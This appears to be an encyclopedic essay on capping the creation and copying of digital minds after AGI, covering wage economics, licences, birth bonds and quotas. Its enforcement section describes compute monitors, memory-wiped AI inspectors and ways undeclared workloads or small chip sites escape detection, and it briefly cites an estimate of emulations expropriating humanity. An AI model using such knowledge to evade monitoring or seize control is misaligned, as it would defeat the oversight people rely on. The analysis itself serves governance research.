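# Limiting the creation and copying of minds after AGI: licences, quotas and enforcement

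## Why cheap copying raises the question of a limit

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. Engineers might build one from scratch, as a form of artificial intelligence, or scan a human brain in fine detail and simulate it, which would produce an emulation (older texts say "upload"). Either kind would be software, and so easy to copy. A copy here means a new running instance of an existing digital mind, identical to it at first but less so as the two have different experiences. Since the early 2000s several philosophers have argued that once such minds exist, somebody will have to limit how many are created. The question would become pressing after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The proposals include licences to copy, money set aside in advance, fixed quotas and a world authority to enforce the rules. All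 of them conflict with the freedom to reproduce that most people now take for granted.

No such regime exists, and the minds it would govern may not exist either. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, calls them "largely hypothetical" for now, though he thinks there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. He counts AI systems with the outward traits of a mind, such as stable goals, a personality and an ability to learn, and leaves open whether they feel anything. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, used a stricter definition, computer systems capable of subjective experience, and surveyed 67 experts. The median expert gave a 90% probability that such systems are possible in principle. The economic argument below holds even if digital minds feel nothing, because software that does a lawyer's work still competes with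 lawyers. Most of the moral arguments, however, depend on digital minds being capable of faring well or badly.

Biology limits how fast humans can reproduce. A couple can produce about one child a year, as Bostrom (2004) points out in *The Future of Human Evolution*, and the child takes about a decade and a half to reach sexual maturity. A copied mind has the original's skills and memories, and it can start work on its first day and make further copies at once. Bostrom puts the potential doubling time of such a population at days or less. If a lineage, meaning a mind together with all copies and modified descendants made from it, started with one member and doubled every week, it would have about 4.5 quadrillion members after a year. The hardware would run out long before then, but without the biological limit, only hardware, money and law would restrain growth.

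### How copying drives wages down

The economic argument comes from Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He assumes that emulations arrive before anyone can program human-level intelligence directly, so human-type labour is still worth paying for.

Hanson's example is an emulation who works as a contract lawyer and does not mind whether there are more of her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy. The original would keep her painting, her spouse and her job, while the copy would start from nothing. She would plausibly agree if she thought the copy would find its life worth living, and it might well do so if its wages, plus the interest on any money it began with, covered some minimum standard of living. The crucial step in Hanson's argument is that the copy can begin in debt. If lawyers earn well above the minimum, a lender can pay for the copy's computer and body, and the copy can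 repay the loan out of its earnings and still be glad to exist.

In symbols, let W be the market wage, m the lowest income that the copy would accept, K the price of its hardware and i the interest rate. Treating the loan as one on which the copy pays interest only, another copy is worth making as long as

W > m + iK.

Each new copy competes with other lawyers for clients, which lowers W slightly. Copying stops when W falls to m + iK. Suppose, with invented figures, that lawyers earn 100,000 a year, that a copy would accept 10,000, and that its hardware costs 50,000, borrowed at 10% interest. The lawyer and her lenders keep making copies until the wage falls to 15,000. If the price of hardware then falls to 5,000, they resume copying until the wage reaches 10,500.

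At that point many lawyers have lost the jobs they had, even though there are more lawyers than ever, and a large share of the profession is copied from one person. The same happens more slowly in trades where no emulation has experience, because lenders can finance copies who intend to learn the trade. A lineage with no rivals could avoid this outcome by limiting its own numbers to keep its prices up, and Hanson expects some copy families to centralise decisions about copying for this reason. Limiting its numbers stops working once there are enough willing copiers outside the family to undercut it.

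How low the wage goes depends on m, and Hanson distinguishes two floors. Copying might stop at a "values limit", where hardly any capable emulation thinks a copy worth making at the going wage. Or it might continue until wages reach the subsistence level, the income that just pays for keeping a mind running. He expects wages to fall past the values limit. The emulations who accept the lowest wages make the most copies, and lenders seek them out because they are the best credit risks, so the wage soon depends on the m of the most extreme few. He does not expect them to become as poor as possible, since some spending on skills or even leisure pays for itself in later output, but he expects other spending to disappear. In a workshop talk nearly thirty years later, *What if Cheap Emulations?*, Hanson (2023) still predicted an economy centred on subsistence needs.

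### From falling wages to a limit

Hanson did not conclude that anyone should cap the number of copies. He thought that politicians under pressure to act would do better to tax copies and give the proceeds to those who lose out. Bostrom made the case for a limit, and *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020) later restated much of it. Bostrom argues that copying is fast, that at least some minds will want to copy themselves, and that an unchecked population of minds grows faster than resources do. Income per mind therefore falls to subsistence unless something restrains copying. He adds that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, could restrain it for good. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, described the impossibility of mass-producing people as a "natural regulation" that the law would have to replace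 once technology removed it.

The claim about speed has met the most open disbelief. In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson assumed an economy that doubles every month. As part of his evidence, he cited a 3D printer that could print about half its own parts in three days, and estimated from this that manufacturing could reproduce itself within weeks or months. Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist, replied at Econlib (2016) that hundreds of bottlenecks stand in the way, from zoning rules to scarce natural resources, and that he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's annual growth rate. Caplan may well be right about growth, but his bottlenecks support the argument for a limit about as much as they weaken it. A slow hardware industry delays the population explosion, perhaps from weeks to decades, but total income also grows slowly, while copying on existing hardware stays as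 quick as before.

Many people might refuse to copy themselves for a life of low pay. Bostrom concedes that couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. Hanson calls declining populations in Europe a "temporary aberration" that arises because evolved preferences lag behind a changed environment, and both writers cite the Hutterites, a religious community that averaged nine children per family. The stronger reply is that most people's preferences hardly matter here, because even if 99.9% of emulated people refuse to copy themselves, copies of the rest will fill the labour market. Hanson told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that most emulations would descend from a few hundred humans, those most productive in the new economy.

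Shiller's forecast raises a different doubt, because he expects demand, more than computing power, to determine the number of digital minds up to 2050. People will want only so many virtual friends, secretaries and game characters. This is reasonable for minds that customers buy as products, but Hanson describes minds that earn their own living, and their number stops growing only when one more could not earn enough to cover its costs. Shiller also says that AGI could radically change his projections and that he does not try very hard to account for this, so his figures do not show which account fits an economy after AGI.

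Population and income rose together over the past two centuries, which counts against the claim that resources lag behind population and made Malthus, who had predicted that population growth would keep workers poor, look wrong. Hanson's explanation, as Econlib (2009) quotes it, is that the economy grew faster than anyone could raise and train people. Bostrom says the same, and on both accounts the rise in income depended on slow human reproduction. A subtler reply to the claim, which Hanson takes from the economist Julian Simon, is that knowledge seems to grow faster when there are more people to produce it, so more minds might mean more wealth for each. This could hold for a long time, but not forever if wealth depends at all on raw materials. Even a civilisation that expanded at the speed of light would, by Bostrom's reckoning, gain resources only at a rate of about t², while an unchecked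 population grows exponentially.

More precisely, the premise is that new minds take up new hardware as it is added, so growth in total income produces more minds rather than richer ones. The number of running minds can never exceed what the hardware can run, because each one uses some of it.

Wages fall for everyone who lives by working, including biological humans, and Shulman and Bostrom note that a wage that keeps a machine running may be too low to keep a human alive. Hanson argues that people who hold shares in firms that lend to copies would get richer without working. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, reaches much the same conclusion, provided that humans have some capital, do not lose too much of it to theft or trickery, and do not multiply too much themselves. On both accounts, humans without capital would have nothing to make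 up for the fall in wages. Caplan doubts that the theft condition would hold on Hanson's own assumptions. Emulations could run so fast that they experienced millennia in one human year, and if each of their generations had a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance over that year would be around 40%. He does not expect this to happen, however, because he thinks the makers of emulations would select them for docility.

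Hanson disagrees with Bostrom most deeply over whether a subsistence economy would be bad. In his Overcoming Bias post *Lift Up Your Eyes*, he says that trillions of emulations living near subsistence do not horrify him because he thinks most lives in poor societies are well worth living. He adds that poor emulations would have easier lives than poor humans, since they would be free of hunger, sickness and grime and would have good entertainment in their time off. He also argues that copying is a choice, and that someone who makes many poor copies instead of one rich one has shown which they prefer, much as parents do when they give up leisure for children. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, he argues that abundance for everyone requires strong limits on population growth, and so means abundance for those who already exist and the worst possible poverty for those who do not yet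 exist.

Caplan answers that economics does not predict the comfort Hanson describes, because an employer who owns a mind could threaten it with pain or deletion. Hanson had argued that pain must not be very useful, since modern employers hardly ever use it. Caplan replies that modern workers can quit, and that employers used pain freely where workers could not, in Stalin's Soviet Union and Nazi Germany. This seems to me the weakest point in Hanson's case, because a poor emulation's good life depends on a legal right to leave, which the wage argument does not establish.

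Securing that right would not end the disagreement, which is partly about how to add up lives. Suppose a fixed income can support 100 comfortable minds or 1,000 at subsistence, and that a comfortable life is worth 10 units and a subsistence life 2. The crowded world has twice the total welfare (2,000 against 1,000) but one fifth of the average. Someone who cares about the total should then prefer it, which philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion. If a subsistence life is worth slightly less than nothing, the crowded world is worse on both measures. The wage argument predicts only that each mind would be poor. Using it to justify a limit also requires a judgement about how much a poor life is worth and whether total or average welfare matters.

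Shulman and Bostrom appeal to such a judgement with a thought experiment. If people could pour garden debris into a biochemical reactor and get a baby every few minutes, societies would very likely restrict the rate, perhaps by requiring a bond from prospective parents or rationing permits, because otherwise a few enthusiasts would soon bankrupt any welfare system. If such a rule would be acceptable for humans, it may also be acceptable for digital minds who can reproduce that quickly. But the example depends on there being a welfare system. A society without one, whose members all thought as Hanson does, might not restrict the rate.

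### Votes, basic income and the welfare of new minds

Some reasons for regulation do not depend on how one values a poor life. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) lists three. Bostrom and Shulman put forward the paper's claims "very tentatively" and say they are not ready to endorse them with confidence.

One reason to consider a limit is that a company able to make minds could also make voters. If it added 51 million copies of one loyal mind to an electorate of 50 million, it would hold a majority for as long as it could pay to run them. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a society must either regulate the making of such minds or change the rule of one person, one vote. They had earlier suggested that a person who makes duplicates might have to share a single vote with them, in which case the number of copies would not affect the election. Concern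 about elections is therefore at least as good a reason to limit votes as to limit the number of minds.

The argument about a basic income is harder to answer. A state with a trillion a year to distribute can pay 100 million people 10,000 each. If 900 million digital minds with an equal claim are added, everyone gets 1,000, which might keep a digital mind in comfort but is too little to keep a human alive. One million digital minds would reach 900 million after only about ten doublings. Paying according to benefit would be even worse for humans, because the money that buys a human one day of life might buy a digital mind a year. Any universal safety net would eventually face this problem if its population grew without end, but copying brings it forward from the very long run to the short run. Shulman and Bostrom see two ways out, which a society could combine. It could favour humans over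 digital minds that have at least equal moral status and greater need, or it could restrict copying. A third option would be to have no universal safety net, which Hanson's investors would presumably accept.

Bostrom and Shulman's remaining reason concerns the welfare of the new minds. Human children are mostly born into the care of people with parental instincts. A firm or state that starts a million minds for profit may have none, and it might create minds who would be treated badly, or who would be miserable however they were treated. This is a good reason to regulate which minds people make and on what terms, but not to limit how many. A cap of one million would still allow a million miserable minds, and a society that looked after every new mind well would satisfy this concern at any number.

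### What a bounded population could mean

A demand that the population be "bounded" can mean at least three things, which have different implications once the economy grows. Let R be the total yearly income available to minds, where one unit is the minimum needed to keep one mind running for a year, and let N be the number of minds.

A headcount cap fixes the number of minds, N. If N is 100 and total income, R, is 1,000, the average income is 10. If R doubles, so does the average, because nobody may add minds to share the gain. The cap protects only the average, so with R at 10,000, one mind could hold 9,901 units while the other 99 lived on one each.

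A resource cap fixes the total that all minds together may claim, say 1,000 units, and lets them decide how to divide it. If R rises to 10,000, the other 9,000 units stay unclaimed and may be used later or never. The cap also limits the number of minds, but only to 1,000, at which point all of them live at subsistence. It therefore limits the resources the population uses but does not prevent the poverty that Hanson describes. A cap can also apply to each lineage separately. A participant in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion proposed "citizen units", each consisting of an original and all its copies, with a fixed vote and a fixed basic income to share among however many members it chose to have. Lineages that made few copies would stay comfortable. Another participant objected that most minds would still end up in the lineages that made many. For example, if ten lineages receive 100 units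 each, nine stay at one member and the tenth makes copies until it has 100, then 100 of the 109 minds, or 92%, live at subsistence.

A guaranteed minimum sets an income w below which no mind may fall. If only R units of income are available, at most R/w minds can exist. With w at 10 and R at 1,000, there is room for 100 minds. When R reaches 10,000, there is room for 1,000, and if people make all of them, each still has 10 units. A fixed minimum therefore rules out subsistence but lets population growth use up every gain above w. If the authority raises w in proportion to R, the maximum number of minds stays constant, so the rule becomes a headcount cap.

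| Rule | R = 1,000 | R = 2,000 | R = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1,000 minds at 1 unit | 2,000 minds at 1 unit | 10,000 minds at 1 unit |
| Headcount cap (N = 100) | average of 10 | average of 20 | average of 100 |
| Resource cap (1,000 units) | up to 1,000 minds at 1 unit | the same, with 1,000 units unclaimed | the same, with 9,000 units unclaimed |
| Guaranteed minimum (w = 10) | up to 100 minds at 10 units | up to 200 minds at 10 units | up to 1,000 minds at 10 units |

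The headcount cap may be the hardest of the three to apply, although it looks the simplest. Shiller points out that it is unclear how to count minds that are not tied to particular hardware and can split or move between machines; one model on one cluster of chips might serve as a hundred people's virtual friends. A headcount also leaves out speed. A digital mind on faster hardware lives through more subjective time per calendar year, and Shulman and Bostrom, citing Hanson, note that up to a point the cost rises roughly in proportion to the speed. A hundred minds running a thousand times faster would still count as a hundred, while using about as much hardware as a hundred thousand at the original speed. A resource cap accounts for this automatically, but a guaranteed minimum does so only if w is defined per year of subjective time, which would make the guarantee very expensive for a fast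 mind.

The guaranteed minimum also works worst when the economy shrinks. If R drops from 1,000 to 500, the average under a headcount cap of 100 falls from 10 to 5. But an authority that has promised 10 units to each of 100 minds owes 1,000 and has only 500. It can break the promise, pause or delete some of the minds, or draw on a reserve, if it made somebody contribute to one before those minds were started.

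## Licences to create or copy a mind

A copy licence is permission to start a new mind, which an authority grants case by case and on conditions. For example, the authority could require money to be set aside before the mind starts. Applicants might include a company that builds minds from scratch, a person who wants an emulation of herself, or an emulation who wants a second instance. Shulman and Bostrom mention bonds and permits in a single sentence and do not say which events would need permission. The choice of events largely determines what a licence can achieve for software, though it hardly matters for human births, which everyone can recognise.

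### What counts as a new mind

A law requiring a licence for every saved file would be easy to write, but it would restrict the wrong thing. A backup on a disk experiences nothing and competes with nobody, while the holder of one licensed file could run it a million times. The law would also discourage developers from storing the final state of the most advanced AI systems whenever an instance stops, which Bostrom and Shulman recommend so that someone could revive them later. They suggest spending perhaps 0.1% of a system's budget on this storage.

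Licensing only new persons would leave an even larger gap. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original. If a court took the second view, an emulation could run a billion exact copies without a licence. Yet each copy would need hardware and could take a lawyer's job, and Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one. The reasons for a limit therefore apply whether or not the copies are separate persons. The rule would also be stricter on a copy edited enough to become a new person than on an exact one, and nobody knows how much editing that would take.

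A limit on how many minds run at once would cover exact copies, but it wouldn't restrict how many are created and deleted over time. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes a practice that would comply with such a limit. An employer saves an emulation's state when it is at its most productive. For each short job, the employer starts a copy from that state and deletes it when the job is done, freeing the hardware for the next copy. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold. If each job takes an hour, a single permitted place would hold 8,760 short lives a year, or 8.76 million if the emulations ran a thousand times faster. Pausing minds would create a smaller loophole, since ten could take turns in one place, each running a tenth of the time, and all ten might still claim a vote and a basic income.

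A better rule would require a licence every time a mind is started, except when it resumes from its own latest state and no other instance has already done so. Backing up a mind, pausing it or moving it to another computer would then not need a licence. Bostrom and Shulman think a mind can survive such a move. If a mind splits in two, one resumes the latest state and the other needs a licence, so nobody has to decide which is the original.

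The exception has to cover only a mind's latest state. If it covered any saved state, Shulman's employer could call each deletion a crash and each fresh copy a recovery. But a mind that lost a day's memories in a real crash would then need permission to be restored, although the authority could grant this automatically if given proof of the fault.

| Event | Licence per saved file | Licence per new person | Limit on minds running at once | Licence per start |
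|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing a backup | needed | not needed | no place used | not needed |
| Resuming a paused copy | not needed | not needed | uses a place | not needed |
| Running a copy for an hour, then deleting it | not needed if nobody saves it | not needed if it is the same person | uses a place for an hour | needed |
| Splitting a mind in two | needed for each file saved | not needed if both are the same person | uses one more place | one needed |
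| Simulating a mind inside another | not needed | needed | no extra place if only the host counts | needed |
| Running a heavily edited copy | needed if somebody saves it | needed once it is somebody new | uses a place | needed |

A mind simulated inside another needs a licence under the rule on starts, but the authority would have trouble detecting it because only one program would appear to be running. Bostrom and Shulman give the example of a digital actor who plays a suffering character so thoroughly that the character becomes a separate mind and really suffers. They conclude that protective rules may have to cover AIs' private thoughts. They also claim that a significant degree of consciousness takes significant computation, so a cruder remedy would be to attach a hardware allowance to each licence, which any inner minds would have to share with their host. Those minds might still suffer,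 but there could not be many of them unless they were very small or very slow.

Gradual editing is harder to regulate, because a mind altered a little every day never starts afresh, yet after a year it may have little in common with the mind that was licensed. Editing does not increase the number of minds, so it does not affect wages or hardware, but the authority's conclusions about the original mind's prospects may no longer hold. Large edits would therefore need separate approval. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an earlier saved state could review the results and approve or veto them. Under the rule on starts, waking that earlier state while the edited mind is running would also need a short licence.

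### Consent and a decent life

One obvious condition is the original's consent, since Bostrom and Shulman list involuntary copying among the harms that someone could inflict unseen inside a computer. This condition protects the original better than the copy. Hanson's lawyer agrees to the copying, but her copy bears the consequences. As the two are identical at the start, the original's agreement is good evidence of what the copy would have chosen. The evidence is weaker if the copy's circumstances differ from what the original expected, or if somebody edits the copy. The condition cannot apply to a mind built from scratch, because it has no original.

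Bostrom and Shulman also warn that a developer could engineer a mind to consent, or that one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into a huge exploited underclass if employers wanted such workers. They therefore add that people should try not to create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation. They propose that a digital mind should spend the overwhelming part of its subjective time above the "zero point", where a life is neither good nor bad for the one living it, and no time far below that point.

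An authority could judge this most easily for an exact copy, because it could look at how earlier copies had fared in the same kind of work. Edited copies would be much harder to judge. Shulman describes developers experimenting with changes to the emulation software to raise productivity, and he expects most changes to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill. The authority would also have to find the zero point, a problem Bostrom and Shulman do not claim to have solved.

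Disposable workers might still pass the test, because a copy that runs for one hour may enjoy that hour. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that dying young may be a large deprivation for someone who could have lived long. If so, a licensing test based only on the quality of the time lived would allow millions of copies to be deprived in this way.

### The birth bond

Shulman and Bostrom's bond has to be large enough to meet the needs of the new mind, and its creator has to post it in advance. Let c be the yearly cost of running the mind and r the real return on a safe investment, meaning the return after inflation. A fund of size B can pay out rB every year without shrinking, so it covers the upkeep indefinitely if rB = c, which gives

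B = c/r.

With c at 1,000 dollars and r at 2%, the creator has to set aside 50,000 dollars. Now let W stand for the total wealth available for bonds (it stood for the wage earlier). The number of minds, N, then has an upper limit:

N ≤ rW/c.

At 2% returns and upkeep of 1,000 dollars a year per mind, a billion dollars supports at most 20,000 minds. If returns rise to 4%, the maximum becomes 40,000, and if returns stay at 2% but upkeep falls to 100 dollars, it becomes 200,000. A bond therefore sets no fixed ceiling on the population, because the maximum depends on wealth, returns and upkeep. If wealth grows by 3% a year, the maximum doubles about every 23 years, but in an economy that doubles every month, like Hanson's, the maximum also doubles every month.

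The bond protects minds least when the population could grow fastest, because investments in such an economy would probably earn very high returns. With r at 100% a year, the bond would be only 1,000 dollars, or one year's upkeep. If returns later fell to 2%, the fund would pay only 20 dollars a year towards a cost of 1,000. A cautious authority would calculate the bond from the lowest return it expected in the long run, and would review it whenever the mind moved to faster hardware. A mind that runs a thousand times faster costs roughly a thousand times more, so at a 2% return its bond would be about 50 million dollars.

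The creator might also borrow the money for the bond. In the earlier example, copying stopped when the wage reached 15,000. Borrowing 50,000 for a bond at the same 10% adds 5,000 a year in interest, while the fund pays the copy 1,000 of the 10,000 it wants. Copying therefore stops at 19,000. If lenders charged only 2% on the bond, the same as the fund earns, the two amounts would cancel and copying would again stop at 15,000. A bond therefore holds up wages only to the extent that the interest on the loan exceeds what the fund earns. It can still keep the copy running when wages collapse, as long as the lender has no claim on the fund.

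The authority would also have to decide how long a life the bond should cover. At 1,000 dollars a year, an hour's upkeep costs about 11 cents, so a bond that covered only the planned lifetime would hardly restrain Shulman's employer. A bond for an open-ended life would restrain him, unless he got the money back on deletion, in which case he would have a reason to delete. To avoid this, the fund would have to belong to the mind or go into a common reserve when the mind ended. Either way, people without 50,000 dollars or a willing lender could not make a copy. Shulman and Bostrom mention an alternative, permits allotted by number, which would not have to depend on wealth.

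### Licensing human parents

Philosophers have debated a similar licence for human parents for more than forty years. *Licensing Parents* (LaFollette 1980) argues that the state should license an activity if it can seriously harm others, if doing it safely takes competence, and if there is a reasonably reliable test of that competence. Societies license drivers and doctors on these grounds. LaFollette says raising children meets the first two conditions at least as well, since parents in the United States abused or neglected more than half a million children a year and many people lack the knowledge or temperament to be parents. His licence would exclude only very bad parents. His later article, *Licensing Parents Revisited*, repeats the comparison with professionals.

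The argument is weakest on whether a reliable test exists. LaFollette cites a short interview, developed by researchers at Nashville General Hospital, that placed 20% of the people interviewed in a risk group. After a year, serious breakdowns between parent and child were four to five times as common in that group as among the rest. At those rates, refusing a licence to the riskiest fifth of parents would prevent only 50 to 56% of the breakdowns. Many of the refusals would also be mistakes. If breakdowns occurred in 2% of the low-risk families, they would occur in 8 to 10% of the risk group, so at least nine in ten of the people refused would have had no breakdown in that year.

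*Parental Licensing as Harm Reduction* (Shields, 2020) reports a general form of this objection from Michael Sandmire and Michael Wald, who argue that any test will fail many competent parents because abuse is rare. LaFollette replies that tests for drivers and doctors also make mistakes, that applicants could try again, and that people who fail keep all their other liberties. Shields adds that a child's interest in not suffering abuse outweighs an adult's interest in being a parent, even if the test wrongs many more adults than it saves children. S. Matthew Liao disagrees, arguing that people have a human right to parent their biological children without first proving their competence. Shields thinks a right that strong makes sense only in a world where it never conflicts with children's rights.

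Shields is more worried about bias. He points to the removal of Indigenous children from their families in Australia and Canada, and to babies taken illegally from unmarried mothers in Ireland and the United Kingdom. In each case officials or institutions claimed to know who was fit to raise a child. LaFollette answers that a parental licence is no more open to abuse than a driving test, and that applicants could appeal. The history Shields describes makes this hard to believe, because those abuses involved decisions about families and have no obvious counterpart in driving tests. An authority that judged whether a digital mind would have a decent life could be similarly prejudiced, for example by treating unfamiliar minds as defective.

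Most Western countries already accept a good deal of intrusion into the lives of people who adopt. In *‘Not for the faint of heart’*, McLeod and Botterell describe their own experience in Ontario. Applicants took 28 to 32 hours of parenting classes and had a medical examination, criminal record checks and a home study covering health, finances and family relationships. For a private or international adoption, a couple paid 1,400 dollars for the classes and at least 2,500 for the home study. The approval covered one adoption within two years, and a social worker visited the couple four times afterwards. Such approval may be the closest existing thing to a copy licence, since the state grants it for one child at a time and sets conditions.

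LaFollette argues that a society that screens adoptive parents should screen biological parents too, and he calculates that adoptive parents were five times less likely to abuse their children. McLeod and Botterell agree that licensing only adoptive parents is unjustified, but they do not conclude that everyone should need a licence. They also warn that screening may not explain the low rate of abuse. *Libertarianism and Parental Licensing*, a blog post that defends LaFollette on libertarian grounds, responds to the objection that licensing is intrusive by arguing that it could reduce total government interference in private life.

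Enforcement is harder for human licensing than for copy licences. Shields considers reversible sterilisation, taking babies from unlicensed parents at birth, and incentives to take the test. He finds serious objections to each, including that incentives put the most pressure on the poorest. LaFollette would accept a milder scheme, with tax benefits for licensed parents and closer supervision of the others. With digital minds, the authority could in principle prevent hardware from starting an unlicensed mind, without touching anybody's body or separating a parent from a child. Deciding what to do about a mind already started without a licence is harder, and raises the separate question of that mind's own rights.

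LaFollette's licence mostly decides who will raise a child, and a child whose parents fail the test can grow up with someone else. But refusing a copy licence prevents the copy from existing, which protects the copy only if its life would have been worse than not existing. If the life would have been poor but worth living, the authority has to justify the refusal by the interests of others, such as workers whose wages would fall.

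### Who owns the right to copy

LaFollette suspects that people resist parental licensing because they believe parents own their children, or are at least sovereign over them. He calls this belief abhorrent. Digital minds could be legally owned, because somebody may hold a patent or copyright in the software that makes them up. Starting a copy would then require both a licence from the authority and the agreement of whoever owned the right to copy.

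Shulman explains why investors would want such a right. Improving an emulation through training and experiments is expensive, and an improved emulation that copied itself as often as it could would drive down its own wages and capture relatively little of the improvement's value. Patents and copyright could limit the number of copies, though Shulman expects great ethical and practical difficulties. He also thinks the temptation to piracy would be unprecedented, because labour is a far larger share of business costs than any software is today.

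Bostrom and Shulman observe that a set of copies may live off the skills they all embody. If the right to copy a mind belongs to the mind itself, any one of those copies could sell the skills they all depend on. Say that 1,000 copies each earn 5,000 a year more than their upkeep, and one of them sells a further copy to a rival firm for 100,000. If the firm makes enough copies to wipe out the extra earnings, the seller gains 100,000 once, but the group loses 5 million a year. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might have to restrict an individual AI's ability to sell the intellectual property it embodies, so that people still have an incentive to invest in training. They also say that closely related instances might hold such rights jointly, which would give the other 999 a say in the sale.

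If the developer owns the right to copy a mind, investment is safer, but the mind is left unprotected, because an owner who could order copies as well as forbid them would decide how often a person came into existence and for what work. Requiring the mind's consent would reduce the owner's right to a veto. A veto is enough to protect investment, since investors lose money when other people make copies without paying. If an original did not want to be copied, the owner would have to pay for its consent or find another that was willing.

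Copying a film without permission deprives its seller of income, but copying a mind without permission and running it creates a captive, who remembers being free a moment ago and whom the captor can mistreat, copy again or delete. Bostrom and Shulman therefore say that piracy of a digital mind can be tantamount to kidnapping and human trafficking. In one respect it is worse than an ordinary kidnapping, because the original is not missing and so nobody reports a disappearance. Destroying the illegal copies, the usual remedy for piracy, would be unacceptable because it would kill the victims.

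### How an authority would know what is running

All of this depends on whether the authority can find out what computers are doing. Bostrom and Shulman say society would need to govern what happens on any hardware that could house a digital mind, including privately owned computers. They compare the purpose of this oversight to that of services that protect children from abuse.

They also propose that, to protect privacy, the inspector could itself be a digital mind. It would receive full access to a computer, look for crimes, report whether it had found any, and then discard its memories of the inspection. Its source code could be public so that everyone could check how it works. Shulman describes a similar scheme for inspection between rival powers. Monitoring teams would regularly be reset to a saved state and could send only short, public messages, so that they could not smuggle out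 secrets in code.

Even if the inspector's code were published, somebody would still have to verify that the inspector on a given machine was running it. Bostrom and Shulman concede that cryptography might also make some things easier to hide. An inspector that starts from a saved state, works for an hour and then loses its memory of that hour is much like one of Shulman's disposable workers. Under the rule on starts, it would need a licence for every inspection unless it were too simple to count as a mind.

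Nobody can build such an inspector yet, but researchers have begun to study how an outsider could check what AI chips are running. Most of this research is meant to support agreements limiting the training of powerful AI systems, and none of the methods below was designed to count minds. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes several methods. A verifier could re-run random segments of an operator's declared work and see whether the results match. It could measure the chips' power use from outside and look for signs of extra work, such as more power than the declared work needs. It could also check the location and owner of random samples of chips, from the factory to their destruction.

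The measuring equipment should belong to the verifier, because an operator who supplies the readings could invent them or replay old ones. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore put an independent probe on the power supply of a single GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026). Kimpson (2026) reports in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* that their program distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy on model families it had not seen, but did worse against some disguises it had not learned to recognise.

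Kimpson instead recorded 23.4 hours of current from one GPU and taught a program to recognise only the declared work, meaning an AI model answering requests or the chip standing idle, and to raise an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training on the test day, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. However, he tested only one small model on one chip, and the operator did not adapt its disguises to the detector. The method also depends on honest recordings of the declared work. If those are corrupt, the monitor can miss hidden training and give no sign that it has failed. There is even less evidence for whole data centres. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used simulated power readings because real ones were not available.

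An alarm in Kimpson's system shows only that the chip did something undeclared. It doesn't show whether that was hidden training or ordinary computing, or whether a mind was running. The problem is worse for copy licences, because if an operator secretly runs a second copy of a declared, licensed mind, the copy will probably look like more of the declared work. Measuring the total amount of computation might reveal it, but an operator who declared one fast mind and ran two slow ones might use about the same amount. The methods also may not carry over to emulations. Scher and Thiergart (2025) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that some of them are highly specific to today's large language models.

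Re-running declared work looks more promising because it could show whether the program is the licensed one. But if the program is a conscious mind, re-running a segment would repeat the experience, on Bostrom and Shulman's view that two runs contain twice as much experience as one. Checking an hour in which the mind was in pain would then cause another hour of pain. Inspectors would also need a copy licence, because the check would start a mind from an earlier state.

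These methods work only on chips that the authority knows about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements and concludes that monitoring known chips and tracking new ones are feasible, but that finding hidden ones is the main difficulty. A facility with 10,000 of Nvidia's powerful H100 AI chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that satellites can usually spot. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive appearance. The 10,000-chip figure comes from one analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

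Missing a site that small may be tolerable for limits on training, at least for now, because training the largest models takes far more chips. But a copy licence has to cover every mind. Nobody knows how much hardware a digital mind would need, but if one H100 could run one mind, that container could run a hundred, and a site just too small for satellites to find reliably could run several thousand. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave consumer GPUs and ordinary processors out of their analysis. If a mind could run on those, the authority would also have to monitor home computers.

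## Quotas on new minds and how to share them out

A reproduction quota is a set number of new minds that a person, lineage or state may create in a period. It caps the total directly, whereas a licence determines only whether one particular mind may start, and a birth bond limits the total only to the extent that money is scarce. Shulman and Bostrom suggest such quotas but do not say how large the total should be or who should receive a share.

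### The replacement rule

The simplest total is the one that keeps the population constant. Let N be the number of minds, d the yearly risk that a mind ends for good, and Q the number of new minds in a year. About dN minds end each year, so the population does not grow as long as

Q ≤ dN.

If 10 billion minds each have a 1 in 1,000 risk of ending in a given year, about 10 million end each year and the quota allows 10 million new ones. Digital minds could face a much lower risk, because they do not age and can keep backups in several places. At a risk of 1 in a million, the quota would allow only 10,000 new minds a year.

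When minds live longer, the rule lets each one create fewer new minds per year but the same number per lifetime. A mind with a constant yearly risk d of dying lasts 1/d years on average, so if everyone has an equal share of the places, each mind may create one other in an average lifetime, whatever d is. The wait to create one is 1,000 years in the first case and a million in the second. A mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human brain would experience even the shorter wait as a million years.

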